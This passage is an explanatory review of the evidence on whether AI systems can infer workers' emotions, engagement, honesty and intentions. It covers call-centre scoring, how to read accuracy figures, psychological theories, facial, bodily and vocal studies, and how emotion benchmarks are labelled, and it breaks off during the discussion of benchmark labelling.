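# Inferring workers' emotions, engagement, honesty and intentions with AI: how good is the evidence?

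## What the systems claim to infer, and how they do it

Emotion AI is software that estimates what people feel from their words, tone of voice, face or computer use. Employers use it on staff and job applicants, and vendors sell related products that estimate how engaged workers are, whether they are telling the truth and what they intend to do. Some of these estimates no longer require a special product, because a manager can paste a colleague's messages into a chatbot built on a general-purpose language model and ask for one. The scientific dispute is about validity, which is how well an estimate measures what it is named after and supports the employer's use of it.

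### From a phone call to a score

Call centres adopted these systems early and remain among their heaviest users. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording. The recordings typically feed sentiment-analysis software, which rates how positive or negative a conversation is, though the 81.3% figure covers only the recording. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but software can process all of them. Employers present this as fairer, since an average over every call should depend less on luck than an impression from a handful.

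Suppose an agent takes a call from a customer with a wrong bill. The system records the audio, ideally with the agent and the customer on separate channels. Some systems then run the audio through speech recognition and keep only the transcript. Others measure prosody, which is how speech sounds apart from its words, using features such as average pitch, loudness, speaking rate and length of pauses. Many do both. A model then maps the transcript or the features onto a label ("frustrated") or a number (62 out of 100), often for short stretches of the call. The software averages the stretches into a score for the call and the calls into a score for the agent's week, and shows the result on a manager's dashboard. The result may lead to a coaching session, a lower bonus or no action. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, from the American privacy group EPIC,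 describes emotion recognition in general, whether from text, audio or video, as a similar series of steps.

An error can enter at any step, and it is hard to spot afterwards because the manager sees only the final score. If the speech recogniser drops the word "not", an expression of satisfaction can become a complaint. If the system mixes up the speakers, the customer's anger counts against the agent.

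Union representatives from eight call centres told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related metrics can change an agent's variable pay by up to 40%. The representatives were often unsure what the software analyses. Developers and managers typically assure staff that only the technical content of a call counts, but many representatives suspected that tone and accent count too. This matters for validity because a system that analyses transcripts can still get words wrong because of an accent, while one that scores pitch and tempo may respond to the accent itself.

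### Four targets, four kinds of check

Vendors often advertise emotion, engagement, honesty and intent together as things their systems can infer. These are separate constructs (a construct is the unobservable thing a measure is meant to capture), and checking inferences about each one requires different evidence.

| Target | What the word refers to | What could serve as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | A feeling at a particular time, such as anger during a call | The person's own report at that time, or labels from observers |
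| Engagement | A more lasting involvement in one's work | A questionnaire, or ratings by people who work with the person |
| Honesty | Whether speakers believe what they are saying | Independent knowledge of the facts and of what the speaker knew |
| Intent | A plan to do something, such as resign or steal data | What the person later does |

Nobody else has direct access to what a worker feels. The worker's own report comes closest, though workers may alter it if they expect the boss to read it. Observers' labels are easier to collect, but they record how a worker comes across, not what the worker feels. In a customer-service job, how the worker comes across may be what the employer cares about.

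Systems that claim to infer engagement can easily end up measuring activity rather than attitude. Someone who types all day may be absorbed in the work, frightened or applying for other jobs. Productivity software has a similar limitation. It mostly detects time spent on tasks, through log-ins and mouse or keyboard trackers, and *How Employee Productivity Monitoring Has Evolved*, from the research and advisory firm Gartner, says this is not a clear indicator of performance.

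Honesty seems the easiest of the four to check in an experiment, because a statement is either a lie or it isn't, and an experimenter who assigns people to lie knows which. Employers seldom know this, and would have little use for the tool if they did. A system that detects nervousness and reports it as deception is measuring emotion instead of honesty, and honest people also get nervous when a manager questions them.

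A prediction about what a worker intends to do can only be checked against what the worker later does, and the employer may spoil that check by acting on the prediction. If the software flags a worker as likely to quit, and the worker gets a raise and stays, nobody can tell whether the flag was wrong or the raise worked.

### Signals and models

The products in use draw on different signals. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* reports that the insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents, Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot that rates how friendly employees sound, a tool named Aware analyses the sentiment of messages in the office chat service Slack, and MorphCast analyses faces in video meetings. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate and breathing.

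Of these signals, text needs the least preparation for analysis, but it leaves out the tone that might mark a remark as a joke. Prosody supplies some of that tone, but a cold, a bad line or the speaker's first language also affects how a voice sounds. Researchers dispute whether a given facial movement has a fixed emotional meaning. Activity logs record keystrokes, mouse movement, application use, calendars and message times, none of which express feeling in the ordinary sense. An email sent at midnight looks the same in the log whether the employee is overloaded or took the afternoon off.

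*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes enterprise products that infer employees' energy levels, wellbeing, sentiment and emotion by combining data from digital communications, IT security, wearable sensors, eye trackers, external social media and location. The products sometimes do this without the employees' knowledge.

Systems traditionally get from signal to inference with a classifier. Developers gather examples, people label each one ("angry", "neutral"), and an algorithm learns to reproduce the labels. The developers then test it on examples they held back. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, cite a speech system that scored 72.25%, 85.57% and 77.02% on three benchmark datasets. They point out that these percentages measure agreement with human labellers, because the "correct" answer in such tests is a human's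 label. Even a system with no errors would only have learned to reproduce imperfect labels. They also expect lower accuracy in a real workplace, because the held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples, sometimes with actors producing the emotions.

A language model doesn't need a labelled collection of this kind. The user supplies some messages and a question, and the model generates an answer from what it has learned about how people write and how others interpret them. One advantage is that it can take account of context, such as the whole thread, a joke from last week, or the writer's project having just lost its funding. Another is that it can answer questions for which nobody has built a classifier.

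The drawback of this convenience is that a manager can use a language model without anyone having tested it for the task. A classifier has a fixed list of outputs, and its developers had to measure its errors to build it. With a language model, a manager can ask "Is she annoyed?" or "Is she lying?" with equal effort and get equally fluent replies, even if the evidence for one kind of inference is far better than for the other. The answer may also change with the wording of the question, so an accuracy figure for one prompt and one type of message doesn't automatically apply to another manager's prompt.

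### How to read an accuracy figure

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result under the same conditions. A tool is reliable in this sense if it scores the same recording 71 on Monday and 70 on Tuesday, but not if the second score is 44. Software can achieve this quite easily. For example, a program that counts words per minute always returns the same number for the same recording. If the vendor calls that number "enthusiasm", the measure is still reliable, but its validity is doubtful, because people also talk fast when they are anxious or behind on their quota.

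When the tool and the check both produce numbers, studies usually report a correlation, which ranges from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they move together exactly). A correlation of 0.3 between a tool's stress scores and workers' own ratings of their stress could be a real and interesting finding across thousands of people, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a worker in the upper half according to the tool has about a 60% chance of being in the upper half by their own rating, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

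Yes-or-no questions require other measures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a tool catches, so a lie detector that flags 80 of 100 lies has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag, so a detector that clears 90 of 100 true statements has a specificity of 90%. A manager wants to know how likely a flagged statement is to be a lie, which neither figure measures. That probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all statements that are lies.

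Suppose a researcher tests this detector on 1,000 statements, half of them lies. It flags 400 lies and 50 true statements, so 89% of its flags are correct. An employer then runs it on 1,000 ordinary statements, of which 20 are lies. It flags 16 lies and 98 true statements, so only 14% of its flags are correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but lies are much rarer in the second. Overall accuracy also hides the problem. The detector classifies 898 of the employer's 1,000 statements correctly, while a program that called everybody honest would get 980 right.

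### Origins, and how common the tools are

Employers wanted to know what workers felt long before computers could estimate it. Roemmich and colleagues trace the practice from the surveys and interviews of the 1920s, through personality tests in the 1960s, to the widespread use of lie detectors by the late 1970s. In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues date the field of affective computing to 1995, when Rosalind Picard, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, conceived it as a way to improve people's interaction with machines. In that setting, the machine is supposed to help the person whose emotion it estimates, whereas in workplace monitoring the estimate goes to somebody else, who has power over that person's pay.

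HRD's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel* says emotion AI is used mostly in call centres, trucking and fast food, and is spreading into offices. How many employers use it is harder to establish than the literature suggests. The most widely circulated figure, that over 50% of large employers in the United States use emotion AI to infer employees' internal states, comes from Andalibi's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), first published in The Conversation. An incident monitor then picked up the figure, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Workplace Emotion-Tracking AI Raises Privacy and Discrimination Concerns* (2024) states it as fact.

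Judging by its links, Andalibi's article probably relies on a Gartner page about the future of employee monitoring, but Gartner's survey covered more than emotion AI. *Watching the Workers*, from SHRM, the American association of human-resources managers, says Gartner found that about 30% of large employers monitored staff in "nontraditional" ways in 2015, such as analysing email text, logging computer use or tracking movement. The share was 46% in 2018, and Gartner projected well over 50% for the following year. CFN's *Workplace tracking is growing fast. Most workers don’t seem very concerned* seems to describe the same survey. It gives the share as more than 50% of 239 large corporations, and its list of techniques includes examining who meets whom and collecting genetic data. Some of the employers that analysed email text may well have looked for sentiment. But the survey also counted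 companies that only logged computer use, so it doesn't show how many used emotion AI, and the true share could be far below half.

A second "50%" in the research literature is easily mistaken for confirmation of the first. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 50% of US employers will use emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. This figure does concern emotion AI, but it is a forecast, not a count of employers. It comes from a 2021 Gartner note in a series the firm reserves for unconventional ideas. A later Gartner figure, 60% of large employers in *The Right Way to Monitor Your Employee Productivity*, refers to worker-tracking tools in general.

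Market estimates are no better as a guide. The Decoder cites a forecast of $9 billion by 2030, Corvite and colleagues cite $43.3 billion by 2027, and *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (*Interactions*, 2025) cites $446.6 billion by 2032. The forecasts for 2030 and 2032 differ about fiftyfold, so they are very unlikely to cover the same products. The *Interactions* article also mentions an analysis of 229 vendors that offer emotion AI for employment, so there are many sellers. The number of employers that buy it is unknown outside a few sectors, such as British call centres.

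### What designers promise

Patent applications show in more detail what the makers have in mind, because an applicant has to explain how an invention works and why it is useful. Boyd and Andalibi searched US applications in December 2020 and found 1,163 that mentioned emotion, mood or mental health in connection with computing. They removed those that didn't automate the inference, which left 879, and then read in full the 86 that described use on workers or job candidates. IBM had filed 16 of these 86.

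About 40 of the 86 applications used text, 37 speech, 25 facial images and about 13 computer behaviour such as keystrokes. Emotion was by far the most common output, named explicitly in 52 applications. Another 27 were said to identify states such as drowsiness or concentration, and one covered attention, engagement and excitement alongside eight emotions. Designers rarely proposed the most accusatory inferences, at least in this sample, whose search terms favoured emotion. Two applications were said to detect lies, and six estimated threat, risk or some other intent.

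Nineteen applications proposed using the output to inform performance evaluations, and eight of these systems sometimes relied on a single source of data, such as facial expressions or phone recordings. One application suggested that employers use its readings of tiredness, stress, anger and "negative attitude to work" to decide whom to lay off. Another described a system that would alert police or medical staff when it detected a "murderous" or "suicidal" mood. A third proposed a system to judge criminal intent and listed the removal of human judgement as a benefit. Even the milder ideas can disadvantage workers. One call-routing system records which agents handle angry customers well, and Boyd and Andalibi observe that those agents would receive more and more angry customers.

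The applications contain little that would let a reader judge whether the inferences are right. Forty-one of the 86 did not describe their training data, and another 17 mentioned it only in the abstract. Applicants leave out details partly to keep them from competitors, and they write broadly on purpose to claim as much as they can. An application also does not show that anyone has built or sold the product. The US Patent Office examines whether an invention is new, useful and non-obvious, and the applicants evidently did not think the usefulness requirement meant they had to show that their inferences were valid.

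Many of them nonetheless claimed to infer the feelings behind a worker's outward expression. One application asserted that haemoglobin concentration, estimated from images of the face, reveals the "more than 90%" of emotions that people experience without showing them. It did not address whether a camera can measure haemoglobin reliably in different settings, or whether haemoglobin tracks inner states that closely. Only one application in the set had the writers of messages label their own text instead, on the ground that the author may be the only person who truly knows what emotion is in it.

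## Theories and reviews on whether emotions have readable signs

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what emotions are, and the answer affects whether software can infer them from outward signs. They have tested their theories mostly on faces, and only some of their findings apply to phone calls and emails.

### Four theories and what each predicts for a machine

The American psychologist Paul Ekman is the best-known proponent of basic emotion theory. The theory holds that a few emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, evolved together with characteristic facial movements that people everywhere make and recognise. In 1964 Ekman took photographs of posed faces to New Guinea, told villagers short stories and asked them which of three faces fitted each story. The villagers chose the expected face 80% to 90% of the time, compared with the 33%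 expected from guessing. *Mapping the passions* (Cowen, 2019) counts at least 140 replications of the basic result by other researchers.

The theory allows for people hiding their anger from a boss or exaggerating their delight at a gift, following what psychologists call display rules. Supporters still expect a core pattern regular enough to identify the emotion. If they are right, engineers need to detect that pattern and allow for masking, and better cameras and more data should steadily improve the results.

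Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, rejects the idea of a core pattern. In her theory of constructed emotion, "anger" is a word people learn to apply to episodes that may have little in common physically. Someone might shout at a careless driver, smile coldly at a rival and go silent with a spouse, and all of these would be ordinary anger, with no masking involved. If she is right, anger has no single sign that a better camera could find, and software could at most pick up how particular people behave in particular situations. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) explain in *The emotion–facial expression link* that recognition doesn't depend on who is looking if basic emotion theory is right, whereas constructivists think it does.

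Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how a person evaluates an event, for example whether it is new, whether it blocks a goal and whether the person can cope with it. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe a version in which particular evaluations directly produce particular elements of a facial expression, and observers infer first the evaluations and then the emotion. A lowered brow might reflect an obstacle, whether the person is furious about it or concentrating on it. Software built on this theory would report parts of a reaction, such as a perceived obstacle, instead of naming an emotion, and would need a good deal of information about the event. Two employees may evaluate the same reorganisation in opposite ways, so different expressions would not be evidence against a link between emotion and expression.

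Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, of the University of California, Berkeley, think the debate has dealt with too few emotions. Cowen argues that people feel and express dozens of states, such as awe, embarrassment and contempt, often blended together, and that they use voice and posture as well as the face. He estimates that the six-emotion scheme captures at most 30% of the variation in the experiences people reliably report and the expressions they reliably recognise. He gives the same upper limit for the main alternative, which describes feelings by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the person is). Software that sorts faces into six emotions would therefore do badly however well it was built, but a model with dozens of dimensions and enough data might do well.

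### The inference and how to test it

A system that labels a scowling worker "angry" relies on three premises:

- Feeling produces the sign: angry people usually scowl.
- The sign is specific: people seldom scowl for other reasons.
- The context is available: the system has whatever else it needs to interpret the scowl, such as what just happened and how this person normally looks.

A system that infers anger from scowls will miss angry workers if angry people often don't scowl, and it will report calm workers as angry if people often scowl for other reasons. Context can partly help, since a scowl right after an insult is less ambiguous than a scowl at a spreadsheet. But a system that needs context is doing more than reading a face, and its makers have to show that it has the right context.

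The most thorough examination of these premises is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), by five scientists from different theoretical traditions. They point out that an observer who concludes from a smile that a person is happy is making a reverse inference, from the sign back to the state. Happy people may be very likely to smile, but a smiling person may still be unlikely to be happy, because people also smile to be polite.

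Barrett and colleagues set four tests. Reliability is sensitivity, here the share of emotional episodes in which the expected facial expression appears, and specificity has its usual meaning. Generalisability is whether both hold across studies, situations and cultures, and validity is whether independent evidence shows that the person was in the emotional state. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% or more as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. These thresholds come from research on how consistently observers label faces, not from the consequences of errors, so an employer deciding on a bonus might reasonably want stricter ones.

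The review concentrates on Ekman's six emotions because researchers have studied them most. A database search combining "facial expression" with those six returned over 700 entries, compared with fewer than 70 for a set that included love, shame and guilt. The review covers adults in industrialised countries and in remote societies, infants and children, and people blind from birth. It largely leaves out 123 articles that measured facial muscle activity with electrodes, because most recorded only one to six muscles and none followed people in everyday life. Its main figures on adults come from meta-analyses (which statistically combine the results of many studies) by Juan Durán, José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and a colleague.

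### How often the expected face appears

The larger of those meta-analyses drew on 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, ask them what they feel and record how their faces move. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression had an average correlation of 0.31 with the measure of emotion, ranging from 0.06 to 0.45. Both averages are well above chance but count as weak support by the reviewers' thresholds.

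Anger is the most often quoted example. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) cites the review as finding that people scowl about 30% of the time when angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives a figure of about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls.

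*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) separated complete expressions from partial ones. Across the six emotions, the complete expression occurred in only about 13% of cases, rising to 23% when partial expressions were included. The correlation between felt and displayed intensity was 0.30. The results were strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Because the paper builds on the same researchers' earlier meta-analyses, its agreement with the 2019 review is not independent confirmation.

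Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It calls the association substantial, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. It also argues that the true figures are higher, because the main analyses excluded studies that compared the same person at different moments and studies of amusement, which could have counted as happiness.

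The disagreement is mostly about what standard to judge 0.30 by. It is a respectable result for a psychologist who wants to know whether feelings and faces are connected at all, but a poor one for a manager who wants to know about one employee, as in the earlier example of stress scores.

The objection about excluded studies matters more in practice, because comparing people with themselves may give much better results. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024) reports that, within the same player in competitive tennis matches, the intensity of felt and expressed emotion correlated at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. Employers' software could in principle build a similar baseline for each worker. But in tennis the context is also clear, since everybody knows who won the point, and the study separated only positive from negative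 feelings. Software that has to tell whether a quiet employee is angry, bored or ill would have a harder task.

Evidence from sport gives reason to doubt that weak emotions in the laboratory explain all of the low figures, though they might explain some. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and which many psychologists have treated as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all while interacting with other people, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

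*Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) similarly reports that most researchers agree some displays accompany some emotions more often than chance, but that the relationship is weak and variable. This weakens the premise that feeling produces the sign, though it falls well short of refuting it. Barrett and colleagues note that no objective measure identifies an emotion, so nearly every study depends on somebody's judgement, usually the participant's own. They therefore treat validity as unresolved and base their verdict only on the other tests. Errors in self-reports also weaken the case against readable faces, because they would lower the measured correlation even if the real one were strong.

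### Whether a scowl means anger

Most studies of spontaneous expressions do not report how often a face appears without the emotion it supposedly signals. Barrett and colleagues therefore rated specificity in adults as unknown. Among other cases, they describe a 1983 experiment in which babies scowled when an adult took away a cookie. The researchers called this anger, but members of the same team later concluded that the movements indicated distress in general.

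Le Mau and colleagues studied adults' facial expressions in 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz. Schatz had asked professional actors to respond to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The team asked 839 people to rate the scenarios for 13 emotions without seeing the photographs. Three trained coders used the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle movements, to record each actor's facial movements. They worked by hand because they found that automated tools systematically misread some movements.

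The team then compared each face with the textbook expression for its scenario. Their match score is twice the number of shared movements divided by the total number of movements in both faces. If an actor's face and the textbook scowl each contain four movements and share two, the score is 0.5. For most emotions the median score was below 0.4. The medians were somewhat higher for fear (0.44), surprise (0.44), happiness (0.50) and awe (0.63), though only two scenarios were about awe. Le Mau and colleagues judge these scores by the same thresholds as the 2019 review, which is debatable because the scores measure how much two faces overlap, not how often people made the expected face.

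Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, a rate similar to that in the pooled studies of spontaneous faces. Half of all the scowls in the collection came from scenarios about something other than anger, so a scowl had a positive predictive value of 50%, the measure used earlier for lie detectors. That value depends on how common anger is, and 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%, were about anger. If people scowled at the same rates in an office where they were angry 5% of the time, only about one scowl in six would come from an angry person.

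Stronger emotions did not make the faces clearer. When the team kept only the 444 most intense scenarios, the average share of false alarms across nine expressions rose from 58% to 77%, perhaps because intense scenarios also evoked more mixed feelings. Still photographs of actors are a limited test, because actors may not feel what they portray and a photographer making a book has reasons to prefer unusual faces. But actors want viewers to understand them, so if standard expressions were the clearest way to show an emotion, actors would probably overuse them.

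Engineers may miss such variety because they typically decide on the categories first. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (2020) describes the usual procedure in research on brain and body signals. Scientists choose a list of emotions, select material that separates them as clearly as possible, train a classifier and treat its success as evidence that each emotion has a signature. Le Mau and colleagues also let an algorithm group the scenarios without preset categories. It produced 80 groups, of which 34 had at least moderately consistent faces. One of these 34 resembled the textbook face for fear, another resembled a blend of fear and surprise, and the rest resembled none of the standard expressions.

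### Signs in the body

Bodily measures seem to offer a way around masking, since few people can control their pulse. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies that measured heart rate, breathing, sweating and other functions of the autonomic nervous system while participants experienced an emotion. They tested whether an emotion such as anger has a "fingerprint", a recognisable bodily pattern that other emotions lack, or is a "population" of varied episodes whose bodily patterns differ between situations and overlap with those of other emotions.

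Emotions changed the body, and about 59% of the measures increased on average. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied widely between studies, and the method used to provoke it, such as films or mental imagery, explained little of this variation. Siegel and colleagues think the results fit the view that each emotion covers a varied population of bodily responses better than the view that each has a distinct bodily "fingerprint".

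Sylvia Kreibig's earlier review covered 134 studies. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, most studies found that anger moves bodily measures in a consistent direction, for example by raising the heart rate and reducing its variability. This is compatible with the finding above, because a consistent response to anger need not be unique to anger. Anger may usually speed up the heart, but so do fear and climbing stairs. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes some measures, such as skin conductance and pupil size, as following arousal more than any named emotion. A chair that measures heart rate might therefore detect that its occupant's arousal has risen, but not whether the cause was an argument, a deadline or good news.

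### What the context contributes

Le Mau and colleagues also tested how much the scenario influences what people see in a face. One group of 842 people rated the actors' faces alone, and another group of 845 rated each face together with its scenario. These combined ratings correlated at 0.74 on average with ratings of the scenario alone, and at 0.56 with ratings of the face alone. The scenario had more influence than the face for 12 of the 13 emotions. The exception was anger, which is particularly relevant to call-centre software. This finding gives the software only limited support, because the ratings show what observers believed the actors felt, and the actors may not have felt it.

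*Context Reconsidered* gives a well-known example, a tightly cropped photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams taken after she had beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Without its surroundings, her face suggests an emotion quite different from the triumph she felt, but viewers who know she had won interpret it without difficulty.

Culture also affects how people read faces. Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea took a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas basic emotion theorists treat it as the expression of fear. The reviewers found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes in small, remote societies, which leaves a large gap in the evidence that emotional expressions are universal.

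Findings of this kind undermine the premise that the context is available, at least for tools that analyse a cropped face or a few seconds of sound. They undermine it less for a system with access to the whole conversation, though even that system will lack some relevant context, such as news an agent received over lunch.

### The case for readable expressions

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues responded to the sceptics with evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (*Nature*, 2021), they used machine learning to look for links between faces and social situations such as weddings and sporting competitions. They analysed some 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*. A neural network rated the faces for 16 kinds of expression, and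 the researchers calculated which expressions tended to occur in which contexts in each of 12 world regions. Each expression had its own set of associated contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across the regions.

The 70% measures how similar the regions were to one another, not the share of faces that the network read correctly. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that facial movements vary without much order. It addresses long-standing complaints that the field relied on posed photographs and on small samples from a few countries. It also supports Cowen's argument that tests limited to six expressions were bound to underestimate how much faces convey. In such a test, a person who reacts to a film clip with awe instead of surprise counts as a failure, even if their face matches what they feel.

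The main objection is that the network, like the classifiers described earlier, learned from human labels. When it labels a face "triumph", it predicts that raters would call the face triumphant. Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. If a guest smiles through a wedding she resents, she is counted as a happy face at a wedding, which strengthens the association between the two. The study shows that expressions, as people perceive them, go with similar situations around the world, but it doesn't test whether feelings produce those expressions, because it didn't measure feelings.

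This objection applies to much of the field. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) argues that agreement among labellers gives expression databases only face validity, meaning that the pictures look right to most people. There is little evidence that a face with the agreed label "anger" predicts what the person will do next. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has a similar limitation despite its impressive design. In that study, 5,833 people in six countries imitated the expressions in thousands of natural photographs and rated their meaning in their own language. A neural network found 28 distinct dimensions in the answers, but these describe only what people attribute to faces.

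*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) gives stronger support to the view that emotions have readable signs, because it compared facial movements with what participants said they felt. The researchers recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. They found 21 dimensions of emotion in the self-reports, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is direct evidence that the face shows signs of many more than six emotions.

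The study is weaker evidence for reading an individual's emotions at work. It reports very large individual differences in experience, and a statistical link across tens of thousands of reactions doesn't rule out frequent errors about any one person. Many facial movements also differed in intensity between Japan and the Western regions even when they represented similar experiences, so software calibrated on Americans could misjudge how strongly a Japanese employee feels. People watching videos for a study also have little reason to hide their reactions, whereas employees who deal with customers often have to.

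Each side has produced much of its own evidence. Barrett co-wrote the 2019 review, the bodily meta-analysis and the actor study. Cowen helped develop the network used in the *Nature* study, and the Brooks paper lists among its affiliations the research division of Hume AI, a company that develops emotion AI. But the two sides' findings conflict less than their conclusions. Faces carry information about feelings, probably more than the six-emotion tests could detect. None of the studies shows that a stranger's face, without context, is enough to identify their emotion with confidence.

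Some product tests still use posed expressions rather than spontaneous ones. In a 2026 pilot study, *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, volunteers posed each expression in separate 30-second blocks. The paper acknowledges that testing on posed faces may overestimate how well the software performs.

### From faces to voices and text

The figures for faces cannot be applied to other signals, because how often angry people scowl does not show how often they raise their voices or write curt emails. Voice and text analysis still depend on the same three premises, so a vendor of either has to defend each premise with evidence about voices or text.

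People only partly control their voices, as with their faces, and bodily arousal affects both. Cowen reports that listeners distinguish 24 kinds of emotion in 2,032 brief sounds such as laughs and sighs, and 12 kinds in 2,519 samples of speech in the United States and India. These results show that voices convey a great deal to listeners, but like the face ratings, they don't establish what the speakers felt. Even defenders of distinct emotional signals, such as Keltner and a co-author quoted by Barrett and colleagues, deny any one-to-one match between an emotion and a set of facial movements or vocal cues. If vocal changes mostly follow arousal, as some bodily measures do, software should distinguish an agitated caller from a calm one more easily than an angry caller from a frightened one.

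Text differs from facial expressions because writers choose their words and can simply state a feeling. "I'm furious about this" is a more specific sign of anger than a scowl, although it could be a joke. But most messages at work contain no such statement, and people can revise an email before their manager sees it, which they can't do with a startled expression. The link between feeling and sign may therefore be weaker in text than in faces, though the signs that do appear are easier to interpret.

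Text also has the advantage of supplying context. In the study by Le Mau and colleagues, written scenarios influenced observers more than faces did, and a language model that reads a whole email thread has something comparable to a scenario. Appraisal theory is another reason for optimism, because messages often describe both an event and what the writer thinks of it. But a scenario that convinces observers may still mislead them about a particular person. Researchers can settle whether this happens by comparing inferences with what writers themselves report, but not from high scores on labelled collections of text.

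### Who has the final say

Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that some of the uncertainty will remain however good the technology becomes. Because people disagree when they label emotions, the paper defines the meaning of an item as the distribution of labels that a given population would assign to it. Suppose that 60% of people would call a message annoyed and 40% would call it worried. Asking more people reduces the uncertainty about this split, but the disagreement itself remains however many people answer.

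Developers usually collect only a few labels per item, drawn from many possible emotions. Inoshita argues that under these conditions nobody can estimate the lasting disagreement about a single item accurately enough. A model may still label a message "annoyed" with 95% confidence, but that confidence is not evidence that it has correctly identified the meaning of the message, even if it detects real differences between large groups.

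Inoshita then adds an explicit moral premise, that people should not treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover. The person who has the emotion also has better access to the context that gives it meaning. Inoshita therefore concludes that this person should have final authority over how the emotion is interpreted, a principle called affective sovereignty. An earlier proposal by Kim (2026) defended the same principle on ethical grounds. Inoshita wants to explain why better measurement could not make the principle obsolete.

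The statistical part of this argument is a useful warning about confidence scores. The inference from labellers' disagreement to what the person felt is less secure. Strangers may disagree about an email whose author knows what she felt, and they may all agree on a wrong reading. Lasting disagreement limits systems that learn from observers' labels, but a system trained and tested on people's own reports would face different limits. Inoshita accepts that a system may have limited authority where disagreement is negligible.

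Barrett and colleagues point out that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, or be unable to put it into words, so self-reports are fallible too. An employer could accept this and still follow Inoshita's rule by letting an employee's statement that she wasn't angry override the dashboard score.

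## Benchmark tests against human labels

Most published accuracy figures for emotion AI come from benchmarks, which are collections of recordings or texts that people have labelled. The scores measure agreement with the labellers, who may be wrong about what the speaker or writer felt. Benchmarks still let researchers compare dozens of systems on the same material.

### From clips to a score

Researchers who study natural speech often use the MSP-Podcast corpus, a collection of short clips from publicly available podcasts. Version 2.0 holds 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers (*Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, 2026). At least five people rate each clip. They choose a main emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt, neutral and "other", and may add secondary emotions such as "frustrated" or "annoyed" (*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech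 Emotion Recognition*, 2025). They also rate valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds) from 1 to 7.

Researchers then reduce these ratings to one answer per clip. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes the usual rule of averaging the numerical ratings and taking the majority's choice of emotion. If three raters hear anger, one hears contempt and one hears no particular emotion, the clip is labelled angry and the other two votes are dropped. Clips without a clear majority get a label such as "no agreement", and many researchers leave them out.

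Text benchmarks work similarly. For GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 comments from the online forum Reddit, three people labelled each comment, choosing among 27 emotions and "neutral". If no two of them agreed on any emotion, two more people labelled it, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

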